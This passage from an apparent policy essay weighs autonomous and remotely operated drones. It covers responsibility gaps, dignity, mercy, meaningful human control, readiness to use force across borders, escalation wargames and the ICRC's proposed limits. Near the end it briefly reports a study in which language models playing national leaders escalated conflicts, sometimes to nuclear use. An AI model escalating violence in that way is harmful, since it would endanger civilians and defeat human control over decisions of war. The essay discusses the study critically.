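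Simpson and Müller turn the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. The children may not be fully to blame for the killings they committed, but Kony and his adult lieutenants clearly are. An adult who gives a child a dangerous task that the child is not yet competent to do is negligent, even if the child is partly competent. The same reasoning applies to a commander who relies on a partly competent machine. This reply is convincing because a person did control the decision to send the child or the machine into battle.

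Simpson and Müller acknowledge that some deaths might still be nobody's fault. They compare autonomous weapons to a bridge that engineers have built to a sensible standard. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, nobody is to blame for the deaths. A drone might likewise kill a civilian even though regulators had set a reasonable standard of reliability, engineers had met it and the commander had followed the rules for its use. Simpson and Müller would accept such deaths only if the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and that risk was as low as technology allowed. Autonomous drones that put civilians at the same risk as human-operated ones would fail this test.

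Another proposal is to settle who is responsible before the weapon flies. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions. A general who did so would have good reason to examine the software and the mission closely. But the agreement would guarantee only that someone was punished, and that person might have done nothing wrong.

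Commanders generally answer for crimes committed by their own troops. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, argues that extending this rule to robots would encourage commanders to use them only when confident in them, but would be unfair to a commander who was not at fault for a robot's malfunction.

Human-operated weapons do not guarantee that anyone faces punishment either. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike, although people had made every decision in it. Horowitz points out that nobody was personally held accountable when an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard. The Kabul case differs from the one Sparrow describes, because officials knew who had taken part and decided that none of them deserved punishment. Stricter investigations could increase accountability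 for strikes like Kabul, but not for those where nobody was at fault. In practice, though, the greater danger may be that officers who were at fault blame the software.

A state can compensate victims even when it is hard to blame an individual. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission, went on a shooting rampage and was charged with murdering 17 civilians. The United States paid compensation even though he had acted outside the chain of command. A state could do the same after a strike by an autonomous drone, but paying the family would not establish who had made the mistake.

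Leveringhaus also questions whether killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for it. On one view, permissibility depends on the intention of the person who kills, and on another, it depends on whether the target has done something that makes them liable to attack, such as posing an unjust threat. On the second view, it could be permissible to destroy a tank that is about to shell a town, even if nobody could take responsibility for the weapon's choice. That view would not justify killing the farmer, who has done nothing to make himself liable.

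The responsibility gap is a strong objection to a weapon that changes its own goals, but a weak one to a drone with a fixed target profile, because a law that clearly specifies who is responsible for a launch would deal with most of the problem.

### Do victims deserve a human decision?

Sparrow later made a different argument, based on respect instead of blame. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people must treat even their enemies in war as human beings with whom they have a personal relationship. In outline:

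1. An attack is permissible only if it is compatible with respect for the humanity of the people it may kill.
2. When a machine selects the target, nobody makes a decision about that particular person, and most people see sending a machine to kill as deeply disrespectful.
3. Using the machine therefore wrongs its victims, however accurate it is.

Sparrow concedes that the lack of a decision about a particular person is not enough to make his case against autonomous weapons, since an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates probably doesn't know who is there either. So he relies mainly on shared attitudes. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no pain, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on social convention. On this reasoning, widespread revulsion at killer robots is evidence that using them is disrespectful. Sparrow admits that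 this makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like. The argument would be much weaker if people became as used to autonomous drones as they are to bombers.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, starts from the nature of law:

1. To take a life lawfully, someone must weigh the reasons for and against doing so, because the rules of war need interpretation in each situation.
2. Software can sort people into categories but cannot weigh reasons in this way.
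3. Nobody may therefore hand the decision to software, even if it sorts people more accurately than soldiers do.

Horowitz quotes Asaro's conclusion that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Asaro would let accurate software advise soldiers but not replace their judgment. Many people would object to a court that replaced its judges with a program, even if the program convicted fewer innocent people, because they think a defendant is entitled to a hearing from another person. Asaro's comparison with justice is less convincing on a battlefield, because soldiers in a trench get no hearing from the crew that shells them.

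Critics of both arguments reply that armies already kill in impersonal ways. Leveringhaus describes a soldier who fires a mortar at an enemy position and kills whoever happens to be there. He argues that if this does not violate the victims' dignity, neither does an autonomous weapon that hits one enemy soldier instead of another. He doubts it makes much difference in modern war that the mortar operator, unlike the weapon, understands what it means to lose a life. In the Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed target coordinates from 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) and never saw the people below. Horowitz adds the firebombing of Tokyo and the first day of the Battle of the Somme, when the British suffered nearly 60,000 casualties. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a direct reply to Sparrow, calls his distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". People who decide to kill can also show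 their victims no respect, as the drone crews in Kherson did.

These replies show that autonomous weapons are not the only ones that kill without regard for the individual. But they mostly compare autonomous weapons with mortars, missiles and high-altitude bombers, whose users cannot see their victims either, whereas the operator of a small drone often can. Respect may also be a matter of degree. If so, an operator who watches a truck for an hour and looks for reasons not to fire shows the driver more respect than a mortar crew or an autonomous drone does. The dignity objection is therefore more persuasive when the alternative to an autonomous drone is a careful human operator than when it is an artillery barrage.

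Some built-in limits could save lives but strengthen the objection to letting machines decide to kill. Horowitz describes the Harpy, an Israeli missile that circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. A more advanced weapon might recognise that the radar was on a hospital and not attack. This would protect more civilians, but the machine would also make more of the decision about whom to kill. Limits on area and time do not create this conflict, because the commander sets them before launch.

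A related objection is that machines cannot act for the right reasons. A soldier who kills a lawful target for fun does something wrong, even though another soldier could have killed the same person for a good reason. A machine has no reasons of its own. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make an argument of this kind and add that nobody can turn moral reasoning into a set of rules. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects their case and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One possible reply to the objection is that the commander's reasons are the ones that matter, as they are when someone fires a guided missile. This reply works better for a drone sent to destroy a particular column of tanks than for one that roams for days, because the commander of the roaming drone may have had no reason to kill the people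 it eventually finds.

### Mercy and refusal

An enemy soldier washing in a river is usually a lawful target, but a sniper might decide not to shoot. Leveringhaus bases his own objection to autonomous weapons on choices like this:

1. It is sometimes better to spare an enemy soldier, even when killing them would be permissible.
2. A person at the point of firing can decide to spare someone, but an autonomous weapon will carry out its programming once it has selected a target.
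3. Replacing the person therefore removes something of moral value.

The argument holds even if the soldier in the river has no right to live. Pity is a good reason to hold fire even when the law permits the shot, especially since many soldiers die only because they were in the wrong place. Leveringhaus says that soldiers have often not engaged the enemy, even under orders. How often this happens is uncertain, and drone crews may hold back less often than soldiers who meet the enemy face to face.

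Leveringhaus accepts that other benefits could outweigh the possibility of mercy, because the attacker does not owe the target mercy. He thinks autonomous weapons would have to reduce casualties greatly to justify the loss of a person's chance to hold fire, and that those who favour the weapons must prove this benefit. If autonomous and human-operated drones killed the same number of civilians, the possibility of mercy would be a good reason to keep the operator.

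Some human-operated weapons leave little room for mercy either. A pilot who bombs coordinates from high altitude decides whether to release the bomb but can't see anyone surrender. A supervisor with half a second to stop an automatic shot has almost no chance to reconsider. Leveringhaus accepts that his argument therefore also counts against many weapons that armies already use.

The law requires an operator to refuse an unlawful order, which makes refusal different from mercy. If a commander orders a strike on a bus full of civilians, the operator has a duty to disobey. An autonomous drone has no such duty, and only a built-in limit that its owners had left switched on could stop it.

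The freedom to disobey also allows people to commit crimes that nobody ordered. Bales killed his victims after leaving his base without permission, whereas a machine that kept to its mission limits would not have left. Whether an army commits fewer crimes with human operators depends partly on whether the crimes start with the soldiers or with their orders. Taking away soldiers' discretion may protect civilians if the orders are lawful but some soldiers are violent. If the orders themselves are criminal, the civilians' best hope may be an operator who refuses. That hope is fragile when the operators' own side celebrates the killing, as the Kherson attacks show.

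### What makes human control meaningful?

All these objections assume that a person's involvement makes a real difference to what the weapon does. Asaro himself warns that a badly trained person who rapidly approves targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. Sparrow raises a similar doubt about a pilot who relies on software to label other aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame, even though the pilot decided to fire. The idea of meaningful human control is an attempt to define how much involvement is enough.

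The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must *track* the relevant human reasons, and its outcomes must *trace* back to a person who understood what it could do. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) calls these conditions the standard account.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the reasons for using force change. If children climb into a targeted truck, the reasons for attacking it change, so a system that tracks those reasons does not fire. The "system" here includes the people and procedures around the weapon, so an alert operator can do the tracking. Tracing requires that investigators can find someone who understood the weapon, not just someone who signed the order. A commander who launched a drone without knowing that it often mistook bread lorries for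 army trucks would not meet this requirement.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so this kind of control is possible without a human in the loop. The table applies both conditions to four cases.

| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An operator watches one truck for forty minutes | Passes if the operator notices civilians and holds fire | Passes if the operator understands the drone and the situation |
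| An officer approves a list of sixty vehicles, with ten seconds for each | Probably fails, since there is no time to notice that a truck belongs to a farmer | Probably fails if the officer does not know how the software chose the vehicles or how often it is wrong |
| A drone spends a day over a farm road, attacking anything that looks like an army truck | Fails, since it cannot tell who is using a truck | May pass, since the commander may understand the danger perfectly well |
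| A drone spends thirty minutes over a closed military area, attacking only tanks | Largely passes if the area really is closed, but may fail if a crew surrenders | Passes if the commander knows how the drone performed in realistic tests |

The officer with the list is in the loop and approves every strike, but has less meaningful control than the commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks for half an hour. The commander can examine the area and the test results before launch, and the limits on area, time and target type keep most civilians out of danger. The case would be even clearer if the targets were incoming missiles, which have no crew that might surrender.

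A decision can meet both conditions and still be wrong, because even an attentive team can misjudge what it sees, as happened in Kabul. The conditions are also harder to apply to people who want to kill civilians. The drones in Kherson responded closely to their operators' wishes, and the operators knew exactly what the weapons could do. Those attacks fail the tracking test only if the "relevant" reasons are those that morality and the law recognise, rather than whatever the operator wants.

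According to Nayak and colleagues, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set a stricter standard for control, which requires deliberate human judgment about each engagement. Every drone that selects targets in an area would fail that test, however tight its limits, and so would the hurried officer if ten seconds were too short to deliberate. Merel Ekelhof argues that people exercise control across the whole targeting process rather than at a single moment. Her approach makes it easier to see that the error in a case like Minab began long before launch, but it also spreads the decision among so many people that each may assume someone else is checking.

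Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions of meaningful control tend to share. Operators need training and clear information, a way to intervene with enough time to use it, a weapon that behaves predictably, and a system of accountability that covers the weapon from design to retirement. A jammed drone would not meet the second requirement, because its operator could not intervene after launch. It could still satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions if the commander had set the limits well, so whether such a weapon is acceptable can depend on the definition used. Nayak and colleagues note that the literature has no agreed score or threshold for comparing systems.

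### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the standard for military robots should be "meaningful human command", not control. They base it on mission command, a way of leading troops that many Western armies use. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the intended result and the limits on what subordinates may do, then lets them decide how to achieve that result. A machine would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent.

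They argue that people cannot directly supervise a drone when jamming cuts the link, and that waiting for a person's approval loses the speed that makes autonomy useful. They call it paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then restrict them so heavily that they lose that advantage. They also deny that there is a gap in accountability, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to the launch. In 2023, Kate Devitt proposed an earlier version of human command that borrows from the instructions patients write about their future medical care. People would specify in advance what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations.

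Commanders already give soldiers this kind of freedom, but the comparison with a machine is weak in an important way. Suppose a commander wants to stop supplies from reaching an enemy garrison. A lieutenant who sees the supply trucks carrying families out of the town will probably realise that attacking them would not serve the order's purpose. A drone will hold fire only if its software can recognise the change and its instructions cover it. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment of which principles of mission command can apply to machines. The answer is "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative.

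Unlike a drone, a lieutenant can also face trial for carrying out a massacre. Someone must therefore still foresee what the machine might do, even if the relationship is called "command". If a commander limits the drone to a small area, a short time and a narrow class of targets, human command becomes similar to meaningful human control over those limits. If the commander gives it only a general purpose, such as stopping supplies, it has a freedom that armies normally give only to people who can understand the purpose and answer for their actions.

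### If machines made fewer mistakes

Proof that machines make fewer mistakes would weaken the objection about responsibility but not remove it. Fewer wrongful deaths would occur, but a larger share of them might be nobody's fault, because a commander who had relied on good test results would have an honest excuse. Sparrow's original objection would also still apply to a weapon that kept learning after the tests, since the results might no longer describe how it behaved.

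Sparrow does not accept the average soldier as the standard for autonomous weapons. He argues that an attacker who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot justify it by pointing out that others usually kill three. He is right about negligence, but some mistakes happen even when everyone takes proper care. In those cases, it is hard to see why people at risk should prefer the more dangerous weapon.

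The dignity objection doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, so it would still fully apply if autonomous drones killed fewer civilians than human operators did. But insisting on human decisions could then lead to more deaths. Suppose operators killed 100 civilians a year on one front and autonomous drones would have killed 60. Keeping the operators would mean 40 more civilian deaths a year, largely out of respect for the soldiers the drones were meant to kill. Someone who thinks dignity can never be weighed against the number of deaths would accept this, but those 40 civilians were also owed respect. Operators might avoid the conflict by using the same software as an adviser, as Asaro suggests. If they then killed only 60 civilians a year, keeping a person in charge would cause no additional civilian deaths.

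The case for mercy would still hold too, though saving enough lives could outweigh it. The demand that someone understand the weapon would also still hold. A commander might know that a drone had an excellent record but not that engineers had tested it only on open steppe. That commander would still not understand what the drone might do in a town.

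## Do drones make states readier to use force across borders?

Drones may affect whether a government strikes at all, which comparisons between kinds of strike leave out. Surveys and wargames suggest that human-operated drones make governments somewhat readier to use force abroad, and that governments usually react mildly when they lose one. There is very little evidence about autonomous drones, which could also remove some of the delays that have given leaders time to back down.

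### An accurate strike can still be illegal

The law on whether a state may use force on another's territory is separate from the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which govern how armed forces fight. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. Unless the UN Security Council has authorised the action, a government that strikes abroad has two main justifications, which are that the other state consented or that the strike was self-defence against an armed attack. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, which is a different test from weighing the civilian harm of a particular strike.

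Suppose a drone destroys an army truck on an empty road in a neighbouring country, killing two soldiers and nobody else. If that country had neither attacked anyone nor agreed to the strike, the strike was illegal, however accurate it was and whether an operator or software selected the truck. Built-in limits cannot solve this problem. An area limit can keep a drone on one side of a border, but no sensor can detect whether the government on the other side has consented.

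Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a state has consented to drone strikes on its territory. Pakistani officials protested publicly against American strikes while privately agreeing to some of them, and in 2012 the country's parliament demanded an end to the strikes. Consent covers only what the host state agreed to, and the host can withdraw it. People who have not seen a private agreement cannot know which strikes it covered.

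Some governments claim that they may strike an armed group in another country without that country's consent if the group attacks them from there and the country is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. This is the most disputed justification, and the United States relied on it when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Supporters argue that a state should not have to endure attacks because its neighbour has lost control of a border region. Critics reply that the words do not appear in the UN Charter and that the state using force decides for itself whether its neighbour has failed. Several governments have rejected the doctrine, and the International Court of Justice has never endorsed it.

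In January 2020 an American drone strike killed its intended target, Qasem Soleimani, who commanded the overseas branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as he left Baghdad airport. The United States said it had acted in self-defence after a series of attacks by Iran and its allies. Iraq called the strike a violation of its sovereignty, and Agnès Callamard, then the UN investigator on unlawful killings, concluded that it was unlawful because the United States had not shown that an attack was imminent.

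Some members of the armed forces also distinguish between how carefully a strike is carried out and whether it is legal. *Chaplains and the legitimacy of drone warfare*, a survey experiment with US Army chaplains, found that they doubted the legality of strikes outside declared theatres of operations even when tight rules protected civilians. The experiment measured chaplains' beliefs, so it does not establish whether such strikes are legal.

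### Are voters readier to support a drone strike?

A leader who sends soldiers abroad risks their death or capture, and may lose the next election as a result. Critics of drones argue that these risks prevent some wars, so drones will lead to more wars by removing them. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) point out that this argument rested mainly on anecdotes, opinion polls and theory, and they test it with experiments.

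In one experiment, 1,000 American adults read a mock news story about al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Each read a randomly assigned version in which the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. They then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". Walsh and Schulzke repeated the experiment with 1,202 people recruited online.

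Drones had no statistically significant advantage over crewed aircraft in either group, and only a modest one over paratroopers. In the first group, the odds that a respondent would give the plan the strongest support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. People who read about drones expected far fewer American casualties, but they did not expect the attack to be more successful or to kill fewer civilians. This suggests they preferred drones because they wanted to protect American personnel.

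The political advantage of drones therefore depends on what a government would otherwise use. Crewed American aircraft have faced little danger from militants in recent decades, so replacing them with drones removes a risk that voters barely notice. The advantage should be greater against an enemy with good air defences, but Walsh and Schulzke note that such an enemy can also shoot down slow drones more easily.

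Walsh and Schulzke also tested whether having drones makes people more willing to choose force when peaceful options are available. Respondents consistently preferred to try a non-violent approach first, whichever weapon the government might use. From all their experiments, they conclude that drones can help a leader build a case for war but are unlikely to cause a major rise in the number of wars.

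Drones may even raise expectations that strikes will spare civilians. In another experiment, support fell when planners could not be sure that everyone they killed would be a combatant. This uncertainty mattered more to respondents than whether the militants threatened the United States directly. Political Violence at a Glance, a website on conflict research, reports that worry about civilian deaths can lead Americans to prefer crewed aircraft.

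Telling respondents that an attack would violate international law also reduced support. When they were told only that it might, and that experts disagreed, support fell in just two of four comparisons. Experts usually disagree about the legality of attacks that governments justify with the "unwilling or unable" claim, so legal objections may do little to reduce voters' support for them.

These experiments involved Americans reading about hypothetical attacks, mostly on terrorists, and presidents can ignore public opinion. Drones may influence officials more than they influence voters. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research finding that American presidents and national security officials are readier to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, surveyed experts and the public in 2016 for its *Drone Proliferation and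 the Use of Force* (2017). Almost 70 per cent of those surveyed were willing to send drones into contested territory, according to *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. But people willing to send a drone there may not be willing to fire a missile from it.

The hundreds of American strikes in Pakistan are consistent with the argument that drones make states readier to use force, but they don't prove it, because we can't know what Obama would have done without drones. He did send troops into Pakistan to kill Osama bin Laden in 2011, when the target was important enough to justify the risk. Drones probably made the most difference for lesser targets, such as the unidentified men killed in signature strikes, because a president seems unlikely to risk soldiers' lives to kill them.

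### When a state loses a drone

Even if drones lead to more confrontations, those confrontations may be less dangerous. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and US Air Force reserve officer, argues that leaders feel less anger and less need to retaliate when nobody has died. Real incidents give this argument some support.

| Incident | People on board | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union shoots down an American U-2 spy plane, 1960 | One, captured | A summit between the two countries' leaders collapses |
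| North Korea shoots down an American reconnaissance plane, 1969 | 31, all killed | The United States mobilises a large force but does not strike |
| Iran fires at an American Predator drone, 2012 | None | Diplomatic protests, then fighter escorts for the drones |
| Turkey shoots down a drone, reportedly Russian, October 2015 | None | No visible retaliation by Russia |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian jet, November 2015 | Two, one killed | Russia bombs Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria |
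| Iran shoots down a US Navy drone, June 2019 | None | The United States prepares air strikes, cancels them and carries out a cyberattack |

Lin-Greenberg told Military Times (*Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?*, 2019) that Iran kept harassing American drones after 2012 but had not tried to shoot down a crewed aircraft. This suggests that Iran, too, saw a difference between the two.

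The pattern has exceptions. The United States did not bomb North Korea after losing 31 people, and it came close to bombing Iran over the loss of a drone. Trump said he called off the 2019 strikes about ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that they might kill 150 people. He also said a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". The Turkish cases are also hard to compare, because Russia had never admitted owning the drone and so could ignore its loss, but could not deny that the dead pilot was its own.

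To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

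None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crewed aircraft did. The drone teams proposed measures such as a protest at the United Nations, a show of force, or moving flights further from the border. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If three of the seven teams would have chosen to strike whatever kind of aircraft they lost, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though seven games are too few to show how large the effect is.

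Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot had been rescued. Pilot deaths therefore don't fully explain the difference.

The wargames have important limits. The players were American military personnel, whereas civilian leaders usually make such decisions. Nobody played Katunia, so no team had to deal with its reaction. The scenario involved only one loss, and Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones. One drone team wanted fighter jets to escort later flights, as the United States had done in 2012, which would put pilots back in danger to protect the drones.

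Restraint can also encourage more attacks. Lin-Greenberg found in a separate wargame that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down. He expects confrontations to become more frequent but generally less intense, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk on his later book. The overall risk of war would still rise if, for example, drones halved the chance that an incident would lead to war but tripled the number of incidents.

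### Losing a drone and being hit by one

The wargames show how officers react when their own drone is destroyed, but not how a government reacts when a foreign drone kills its people. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* separately asks whether a state under attack sees a strike differently if the aircraft had no pilot on board. The deaths are the same, but the attacker has risked less, which might make the attack seem less serious or more contemptuous.

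Five days after a US drone strike killed Soleimani, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, more than 100 of whom suffered brain injuries. Within hours, an Iranian air-defence crew expecting a counter-attack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Soleimani's rank makes this case unusual, but it shows that a precise drone strike can lead to events that kill far more civilians than the strike itself.

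### What autonomy might change

Neither Lin-Greenberg's wargames nor Walsh and Schulzke's experiments involved drones that select their own targets, so applying their results to autonomous weapons is extrapolation. Lin-Greenberg lists greater autonomy among the unanswered questions in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an MIT article about his book.

Replacing a crewed aircraft with a human-operated drone takes the pilot out of danger. Autonomy may add little to the political appeal of long-range drones, because an operator in Nevada is already safe. Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to create new moral problems about the decision to go to war, unless they make war so easy that leaders come to see no downside to it. Autonomy could matter more for short-range drones, whose operators work near the front and are in danger.

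Grey and Segerie (2025), in their review *The AI Risk Spectrum*, name speed, cost and resistance to jamming as the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. A pilot normally flies one attack drone at a time, so an army with 200 trained pilots can attack with about 200 drones at once. If software does the flying and targeting, the limit becomes how many drones the army can buy and launch. A small state or armed group could then carry out a large cross-border attack without first training hundreds of pilots.

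Grey and Segerie also write that studies suggest countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. They cite another paper for this and do not describe any of the studies. The claim is plausible, but the experiments on drones and public support tested only the effect of keeping soldiers out of danger, which human-operated drones already do.

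A drone without a radio link can't have its controls jammed, but its commander can't call it back either. Trump was able to call off a strike in 2019 because people were still waiting for the order. If he had already sent autonomous drones with no link, only their own limits on time, area or targets could have stopped them. Similarly, drones launched an hour before a ceasefire might still be searching for targets after it begins.

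### Whose drone was it?

A state that wants to respond lawfully to an attack must first establish who carried it out. The radio signals of a human-operated drone can help investigators find its operator. If a drone transmits nothing, they must rely on wreckage, radar tracks and intelligence about where it came from. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia contained commercially sold American computers, so their parts alone did not identify the sender, although in an open war with Russia there was little doubt.

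It is harder to identify an attacker that denies being at war. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, while Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. Such uncertainty can prevent a hasty war, but it can also let an attacker escape the consequences or lead the victim to punish the wrong country. The attack did not require autonomous targeting, since pre-programmed weapons can hit fixed sites without a radio link, but autonomy would extend the problem to moving targets.

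It can also be hard to tell whether an attack was intended. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Moscow said it had not meant to strike Polish targets, and Belarus suggested that jamming had sent the drones off course. If drones could select their own targets, a government could also blame the software for what they hit, even if the attack was deliberate. A government whose drone attacked by accident might not be believed.

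### Escalation at machine speed

Horowitz, and separately Grey and Segerie, compare clashes between opposing autonomous forces to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive some American shares down to one cent before prices recovered within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one important market helped stop the fall, but two hostile armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both sides.

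A military version might begin when false satellite signals send a surveillance drone across a border. The second side's defences shoot it down. The first side's software registers an attack and launches drones against the missile battery that fired, killing its crew. The second side's software then strikes their launch site. Soldiers on both sides could be dead before either government knew about the first mistake, and leaders would then be responding to deaths rather than the loss of a machine.

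Hardly anyone has directly tested whether drones make states readier to use force across borders. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. They found that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. They also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better, because risking lives shows commitment. It is hard to know how much of the escalation was due to autonomy, because there was no matching game in which people controlled every weapon.

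Grey and Segerie cite a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which language models played the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models sometimes escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Grey and Segerie present this as evidence that AI systems are more aggressive than human strategists, but the simulation had no human players. The models are several generations old, and they were choosing national policy, whereas a drone's targeting software checks whether an object matches a profile. The study is a reason not to let such models decide whether to go to war, but it is weak evidence about drones.

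In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. But people under pressure also make fatal mistakes, as an Iranian air-defence crew did in 2020 when it shot down a Ukrainian airliner. Keeping a person involved reduces the risk of a mistaken attack only if that person has time to question the warning.

### Machines that shoot down other machines

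The best case for letting weapons act at machine speed is defence. Horowitz describes the close-in weapon systems that more than two dozen armed forces use to protect ships and bases. An operator normally picks out incoming missiles or aircraft, but can switch the system to automatic when there are too many to handle, and can stop it with an override. If hundreds of drones were approaching a city, waiting for a person to approve each shot could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

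Good defences can also make retaliation less urgent. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its allies intercepted almost all of them. Israel responded with a limited strike. If the attack had killed hundreds of people, Israel's leaders would have been under much more pressure to start a wider war. People and crewed jets carried out much of the interception, so the attack shows that interception is valuable but not that autonomy is. But a government that feels safe behind its defences might take more risks abroad.

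Automatic defences can still hit the wrong aircraft, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003. The danger is lower if the system fires only at objects that are too small or too fast to carry people, and only over the state's own territory. Such a system could shoot down the stray surveillance drone, but it could not launch the counter-attack that killed the missile crew unless somebody had given it permission before the crisis to strike across the border.

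## What rules do states want for each kind of drone?

No treaty deals specifically with human-operated drones, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons don't cover them. Most governments want binding rules for autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel oppose such rules. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend two more years working on an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

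### Why the talks leave out most drones

A crew that flies a drone by live video must follow the same law as a crew that fires a howitzer. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an explainer from a Turkish broadcaster, distinguishes remotely operated drones from killer robots because a person may make all the decisions about targets and force. In 2021, The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* excluded the drones the United States had flown in Afghanistan and Iraq for the same reason.

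The rules that single out drones mostly concern exports. Hindustan Times describes two voluntary arrangements. The 35 governments in the Missile Technology Control Regime restrict exports of missiles and drones by payload and range, most strictly for those that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The American Reaper exceeds both figures, although since 2020 the United States has applied the rule less strictly to slower drones. The altered camera drones that killed people in Kherson fall far below both. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Neither arrangement covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. In 2016 about 50 governments also signed a non-binding declaration on exporting and using armed drones responsibly.

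One objection to this arrangement is that it does not cover most of the people drones kill today. UN monitors verified 775 civilian deaths from short-range drones in Ukraine in the first ten months of 2026, while the best-documented strike by an autonomous drone killed three people. Even if every army had obeyed a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would probably have prevented very few of the 775 deaths.

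The usual answer is that the law already forbids the worst of these attacks. UN investigators called the Kherson attacks war crimes, and a new treaty banning pilots from bombing civilians such as cyclists would only repeat the existing rule. There is no way to arrest the pilots and their commanders, and Russia does not recognise the investigators.

Stricter enforcement of the law fits Kherson but not every case. The American review of the Kabul strike found that nobody had broken the law, so stricter enforcement might have changed nothing there. The United States never published the patterns of behaviour it accepted as grounds for a strike in Pakistan. Governments could agree to publish such criteria, investigate every credible report of a civilian death and release the findings. These rules would apply to any aircraft, with or without a pilot.

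Today's death toll is also a poor guide to which weapons need new rules. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies used them widely, and nobody can count the injuries this prevented. Existing law is also unclear about how much a commander must know about a target before an autonomous weapon attacks it.

### What the Red Cross proposes

Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A drone whose software kept learning during its mission would probably fall under this ban. According to the news agency AP, the ICRC contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path.

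The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to apply force to people directly. A drone that searched for the heat and outline of a human body would be illegal even if every person it found was a soldier. The ban would not protect a tank's crew, because a tank counts as an object.

All other autonomous weapons would face five kinds of limit:

- **Target:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not trucks that farmers also drive.
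- **Place:** only situations in which no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Time:** only for a period short enough that the commander can foresee what the weapon will meet.
- **Scale:** only as many strikes as one person's judgment about a specific attack can cover.
- **Supervision:** a person must be able to watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

Applied to weapons discussed earlier, the proposal would give roughly these results.

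| Weapon | Result under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Drone that hunts people by body heat | Banned |
| Drone that looks for propane tanks in a city, as in Zaporizhzhia | Ruled out by the limits on target and place |
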